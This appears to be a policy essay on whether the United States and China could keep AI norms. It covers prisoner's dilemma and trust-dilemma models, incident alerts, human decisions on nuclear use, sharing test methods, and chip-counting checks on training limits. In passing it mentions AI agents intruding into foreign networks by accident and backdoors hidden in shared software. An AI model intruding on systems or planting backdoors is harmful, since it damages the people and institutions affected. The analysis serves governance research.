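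Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention's forum. In October, 163 states supported a call for negotiations in a vote of a General Assembly committee, where a majority can decide. There is a precedent in the campaign against landmines. After the convention's members agreed only to weak limits, countries that wanted a full ban negotiated one elsewhere and signed it in 1997. The United States, China and Russia never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way might put pressure on the American and Chinese governments, but it could not bind them.

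The 1980 convention has produced at least one ban that includes both countries. In 1995 its members prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had been marketing such a weapon, and the American military had laser programmes of its own, yet both countries later joined the protocol. As far as outsiders know, no army has used these lasers on any scale. The lasers were not important to either military, and doctors could recognise the injuries. But nobody can tell from a bombed building whether an officer spent an hour on the decision, 20 seconds or no time at all.

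## Which norms the two governments could keep

A government could quietly break a promise about how carefully its officers approve targets. Some other promises about AI would be easier to check, and a few would hardly tempt anyone to cheat. Rivals can keep a norm without trusting each other, but probably only under three conditions:

- Both prefer joint restraint to no restraint.
- Each would probably notice if the other broke the norm.
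- Each could bear the loss if the other cheated once.

The 1972 naval rules met all three, but the 2015 cyber pledge did badly on detection.

### A game in which cheating pays

Suppose that every year the United States and China each choose whether to restrain their AI companies or let them race. Each gets 3 points if both restrain and 1 if both race. If one restrains while the other secretly races, the one that races gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In any single year, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

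If the game repeats, a government that cheats now may lose the other's restraint later. Let d be the weight a government gives to the next year, so that if d is 0.8, a point next year is worth 0.8 of a point today. Let q be the chance each year that the other side catches a government cheating, after which both race permanently.

A government that cheats for one year gains 5 − 3 = 2 points. If the other side catches it, it gets 1 point instead of 3 in every later year, a loss worth 2d/(1 − d) points today. Restraint holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

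q × (3 − 1) × d/(1 − d) ≥ 5 − 3

Solving for q gives:

q ≥ (5 − 3)(1 − d) / (d(3 − 1)) = (1 − d)/d

Whether a government can be deterred from cheating depends on d, the weight it gives next year relative to this year. If d is 0.8, the yearly chance of catching a cheat must be at least 0.25. If d is 0.6, the chance must be at least about 0.67, and if d is below 0.5, even certain detection will not deter cheating. A president who will soon leave office, or who thinks the next model could settle the race, gives later years little weight and is therefore harder to deter.

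These numbers are only illustrative, and the formula ignores false alarms, such as when investigators mistake a criminal's work for a government's. If there were a 5% chance each year of a false alarm ending the agreement, two governments that never cheated would keep it for 20 years on average. They could respond to a first suspicion with questions instead of a permanent race, but a milder penalty would also deter cheating less.

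The formula also assumes that the victim can start racing again and hold the cheater to 1 point a year. If one year of cheating produced a decisive lead, the victim could not do that, and the reward for cheating would be much larger than 5 points. With d at 0.8, even certain detection no longer deters cheating once the reward passes 11 points, so it matters whether each side could withstand being cheated once.

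### When assurance is enough

Suppose the cheat gets 2 points instead of 5, perhaps because racing alone risks an accident that would hurt the cheat too. A government that expects the other to restrain gets 3 points by restraining and only 2 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. It will still race if it expects the other to race, because restraining alone earns 0 points. Restraint is the better choice for a government that thinks the other is at least 50% likely to restrain.

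This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Threats of punishment matter much less than in the prisoner's dilemma. The two sides mainly need good reasons to believe each other, which dialogue or an exchange of information might provide.

Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that a race to build AI far beyond human ability is a trust dilemma, because the dangers are so great that both states would rather cooperate. They thought neither government would need to care about humanity as a whole to prefer cooperation.

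Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found that either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma could apply. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. If leaders fear losing the race more than they fear catastrophe, both states race. This outcome is most likely when the countries are nearly level, and this case includes the prisoner's dilemma. If leaders fear catastrophe more, they face a trust dilemma, and if they fear it enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leading country pauses but the other races, hoping to overtake it.

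Roussel and colleagues saw little room yet for a moratorium, but thought the room was growing as fear of AI increased. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. Such polls are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result by modelling two companies that share a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, a more cautious strategy is stable, but racing at full speed regardless is not. In between, either pattern can last, so much depends on what each company expects the other to do.

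In the cautious pattern, the leading company stops at a chosen point and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up, while the company behind keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. If so, the United States would sometimes have to wait while China closed the gap, which American officials would find very hard to accept.

Whether mutual caution is better for both sides can depend on the estimated risk of disaster, even when the other payoffs stay the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who both cut corners earn more each round than two who are both careful. Over the whole game, two careful players expect 59 points each, while two careless players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. The careful pair therefore does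 better only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%.

Trump's public estimate of the risk appears to be far lower. In September he dismissed the idea of AI taking over as a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. If he believes that, he has little reason to want joint limits on development, although he might still want a hotline.

Different AI issues may present governments with different strategic games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for greater capability as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts, and standard-setting as a coordination problem. These labels are a design choice and were not derived from how governments behave. Still, they suggest that two governments could keep a promise on one issue even if they fail to agree on slower development.

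### What the two countries' own documents have in common

There is less evidence than theory about what both governments want. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including regulations, government standards, draft laws, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. Bilingual researchers labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed, then rated the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak.

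The study found that American and Chinese documents overlapped strongly on the need for reliable systems and for telling users how those systems work. Documents from both countries also supported using AI to make other systems safer, for example by spotting cyberattacks, and bringing companies and experts together to discuss policy. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, testing and outside audits, and weak on privacy, legal liability and controls on inputs such as data and computing power.

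The two countries agreed most readily on matters that would require few concessions from their governments. Both governments can want reliable chatbots, for example, without giving anything up. There was little overlap on limits on computing power, which would be much harder to accept.

The study has other limits. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many from the Biden order that Trump later revoked. Two researchers rated the overlaps and settled disagreements by discussion, and the team didn't formally measure how consistently it had marked passages. A passage about a risk doesn't show what a government would give up to reduce it.

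### Five candidate norms

The following table gives rough judgements on how five possible norms would meet the three conditions.

| Candidate | Do both sides prefer it to nothing? | Would each notice a breach? | Could each bear one breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious AI incidents | Yes, in writing | Sometimes, if an agent leaves traces | Usually |
| Human decisions on nuclear use | Yes, in writing | Probably not | Not if it led to a launch |
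| Keeping attack tools from non-state groups | Probably | Yes for published models, less so for stolen ones | Usually for hacking, perhaps not for biology |
| Sharing test methods | Probably, if the methods reveal little | Only partly | Yes |
| Limits on training | Not at present | Only with better inspection | Not if the cheat gained a decisive lead |

#### Reporting serious incidents

An incident channel is the easiest candidate to defend, because both governments agreed to one in writing and neither gains if the other mistakes an accident for an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent described each side promptly warning the other about incidents involving its own models. This would make sense, because the government that sends the warning would usually be the one that can reach the developer.

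*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) also treats incident reporting as a possible area for joint work. A common definition of an incident would let each country keep its own reporting system while making the reports comparable.

The main objection is that a government might hide its worst incidents or use the channel to blame the other side. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, Frudd reports. A Chinese official who heard that might expect Washington to cite any alert from Beijing as an admission of fault.

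The two governments could reduce this problem by keeping alerts confidential, as their militaries do with the details of their maritime talks. They can't prevent all concealment, but a government has good reason to report an intrusion that the victim will probably find anyway, since silence would look worse later. Such intrusions are also the most likely to cause a dangerous misunderstanding. The government receiving an alert can keep investigating, so it loses little if the alert is false.

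#### Human decisions on nuclear use

The Lima sentence of 2024 already states this promise. Compliance would be extremely hard to verify, and one breach could be catastrophic, so the promise looks poor on two of the three conditions. But neither president has an obvious reason to break it, because a leader who let software launch nuclear weapons would give up his own control of them. In November Bessent said the wider understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" over the technology, The Straits Times reported. His claim is plausible for the nuclear promise but less so for drones.

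The objection is that fear can give a country a reason to cheat. A country that expects an enemy to destroy its leaders in a first strike may want a system that retaliates without them, as the Soviet Union did, and in that case a spoken assurance is not enough.

Sharing some technical information might help. Bucknall and colleagues cite the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, and the United States also benefited if Soviet weapons were safer. American and Chinese officers could similarly describe in general terms where a person must approve an order, without showing each other the software. Neither side could prove that its description was complete, but each would have a more specific promise from the other than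 a sentence in a readout.

#### Keeping attack tools from criminals and terrorists

Neither country benefits if terrorists can use AI to make a virus that spreads across borders. But the evidence of shared concern is stronger for hacking than for biology. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American documents often mentioned biological and chemical weapons, while Chinese documents mentioned them less. A Chinese standards committee included such weapons in a 2024 draft but removed them from a later one. A Chinese testing institute asked models about hazardous chemicals, but it classified the subject under content security, alongside gambling and pornography.

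On hacking, Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese standard mentioned the use of AI to write malicious software, while Biden's order mentioned AI that could carry out cyberattacks by itself. Documents from both countries discussed theft of model parameters. In September 2026, Mint reported, China's internet regulator warned in an updated safety framework that AI could make cyberattacks more sophisticated and easier to carry out on a large scale. Vesti.bg reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned of danger to infrastructure and also to "political security" and ideological stability. He would probably want a norm against misuse to cover speech that Americans consider lawful. The two sides would therefore need to agree on a short list of banned abilities rather than a general promise to prevent misuse.

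*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects joint statements in which Americans and Chinese warned about misuse. Several came from scientists in unofficial dialogues, so those are weaker evidence about government policy than the Bletchley Declaration, which both governments endorsed.

Chinese developers could object that a rule against publishing dangerous models would fall mainly on them, because many of their models are open-weight. The rule would be fairer if it also covered what closed models may do for customers, and if it named only a few abilities, such as detailed help with making a more dangerous virus, so that most models could stay open.

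Washington should also value the fact that outsiders can test open-weight models, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, because this makes a breach of a norm fairly easy to find. Finding a breach would not undo it, however, and while software companies may be able to repair the flaws that a hacking model exploits, countries may have no vaccine for a new virus. Both governments therefore have good reason to test for biological abilities before release, even if they leave tests for hacking until later.

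Neither government is likely to give up its own cyber tools. Each could still try to stop companies from publishing such tools, although the other government would struggle to tell a criminal from a hacker secretly working for the state. Siddiqui and colleagues recommended a wider government dialogue on national security, in which a subgroup could work on keeping advanced AI from non-state groups that worry both countries. A norm limited to such groups would be easier to agree on than one that covered the two governments' own spying.

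#### Sharing test methods

Bessent expected officials to exchange methods for testing models before release, and documents from both countries call for standardised tests. The objection is that sharing these methods might teach a rival how to build a better model or weapon.

Bucknall and colleagues examined this worry in detail. They asked whether joint work could advance AI in general, help one rival more than the other, reveal secrets or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They compared four kinds of work:

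- Research on verification, such as ways to confirm how much computing power a developer used.
- Shared protocols, including procedures for reporting incidents or protecting model parameters.
- Common infrastructure, such as software for running tests or a shared computing cluster.
- Evaluations, which measure what a model can do or how safely it behaves.

They judged verification research and shared protocols to be less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations. Officials writing a protocol can usually work from what both sides already know. But testing a model for dangerous abilities may require techniques that get the best possible performance from it, and a developer could use the same techniques to improve a product. Their example is telling a model to "think step by step", which testers found useful and developers now build into some products.

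These are expert judgements, not experimental results, and Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks without measuring the benefits. Officials who compare only what both sides have already published take little risk but may learn almost nothing.

Siddiqui and colleagues gave somewhat different advice, which was that officials should discuss tests for abilities that threaten national security and leave the reliability of commercial products to standards bodies. Bucknall and colleagues found that security tests carried a particular risk of revealing secrets. The two recommendations are compatible if officials agree on which abilities to test for and what result should cause alarm, but keep the test questions to themselves.

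When testing a model's hacking ability, each side might promise to report how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on. Neither would have to reveal the targets. Each would still have to take the other's results partly on trust, but an expert could tell whether two laboratories had measured roughly the same thing.

Either government could withhold its best methods, and the other might never know. That would be disappointing, but neither would be in more danger than if they had exchanged nothing, so a single breach would be tolerable.

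#### Limits on the pace or scale of training

Limiting how fast companies improve their models, or how much computing power they use to train one, would do the most to slow a dangerous race, but it has the least support from the two governments.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk supported the slowdown that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026, but Beijing did not. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). A ministry statement relayed by RBC-Ukraine, which cited NBC News, said more directly that nobody could stop the development of AI and that countries should manage its risks together instead of holding it back.

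Beijing had reason to be suspicious of Amodei's proposed AI slowdown. He also wanted the United States to keep its lead and tighten export controls on China, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. The state newspaper Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook". A country that is behind would naturally ask whether it could catch up before any slowdown began.

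In December, Chinese advisers were still rejecting calls to slow frontier AI research. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises the government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "Development is paramount". Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. That position is compatible with safety tests but not with a general limit on training.

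Some remarks suggest otherwise. Xi spoke in July about losing control of AI, and after Shenzhen Trump told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reports. Trump added that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. A binding limit on training might do so, because some companies' share prices depend on rapid progress.

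The strongest objection to such norms is that one side could cheat and gain a decisive lead before anyone noticed. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a rival has less time to respond. The pace of development is therefore especially hard to limit, since inspectors would have to know what a laboratory's unreleased models can do. They could check the scale of training more easily, by counting chips and the hours they run.

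*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a limit on computing power as a stand-in for a limit on danger, because experts do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a more precise rule. Biden's order had a similar threshold, but it only required reporting. Developers had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

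*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how a government might show it was keeping to such a limit. The government would account for all large-scale use of AI chips on its territory, so that no unexplained computing power remained for a forbidden project. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If its operators could explain only 6 million, inspectors would ask what happened to the other 1.2 million. Checking chip use in this way should be less intrusive than asking to see a laboratory's algorithms.

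Inspectors could use devices attached to the chips, security features built into them, or reports from whistleblowers. Bucknall and colleagues say the hardware methods are still at an early stage and warn that the devices would have to resist tampering. Inspections might also expose details of a data centre's equipment and security. For this problem, Bucknall and colleagues see a partial answer in the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with approved sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspection device could similarly report only total chip use. Experts from both countries could publish its software and pay anyone who found a backdoor.

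Inspectors can count chips only in data centres they know about. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad and obtain some chips through smugglers, so they may not want a full count. As developers find ways to train better models with less computing power, a fixed threshold would permit more dangerous models each year, so the two governments would have to keep lowering it.

Supporters reply that fear of catastrophe could remove the reason to cheat, as it does in Roussel and colleagues' model, so inspectors would need to provide only adequate assurance. But neither government appears that afraid. They could still study inspection methods together before agreeing on any limit. The United States and the Soviet Union ran joint experiments on how to verify nuclear tests, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with helping later agreements. Joint research would leave both governments free to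 train models, and it would give them tested inspection equipment to use if an accident persuaded them to agree on a limit.

### The case against talking

Some sceptics think the country that is behind would use talks to buy time. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. In response to a 2025 call for a halt to superintelligence, the institute noted that the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to develop it, with more than $53 billion in investment. The institute said a unilateral American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

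That is a good argument against stopping alone, but it does not apply to most of what the two governments are discussing. Incident alerts, the nuclear promise and an exchange of test methods would not delay any model. Talks could still give China more time if Washington postponed new chip controls to protect them. But Washington tightened the chip rules just before the Shenzhen summit despite the AI dialogue.

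Another worry is that American experts would give away know-how. This risk is most serious in tests of hacking and biological weapons, where government staff may know things that no company has published. It is less serious in ordinary safety research. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers already write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been the Americans' most frequent foreign partner since 2017. Officials can discuss what counts as an incident and still avoid the most sensitive tests.

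Some Americans think that staying ahead would make cooperation unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that they might be right if export controls and very strong security around model parameters preserved the American lead. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was to keep American laboratories at the frontier.

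An American lead would help with defence, but only for a while. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and many are open-weight, so abilities that only American companies have today could be available to anyone within a year. A lead also would not stop American AI agents from getting into a Chinese network by accident. The race for that lead may be dangerous too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. This forecast is difficult to test, but if it is right, refusing to talk carries a risk that the sceptics leave out.
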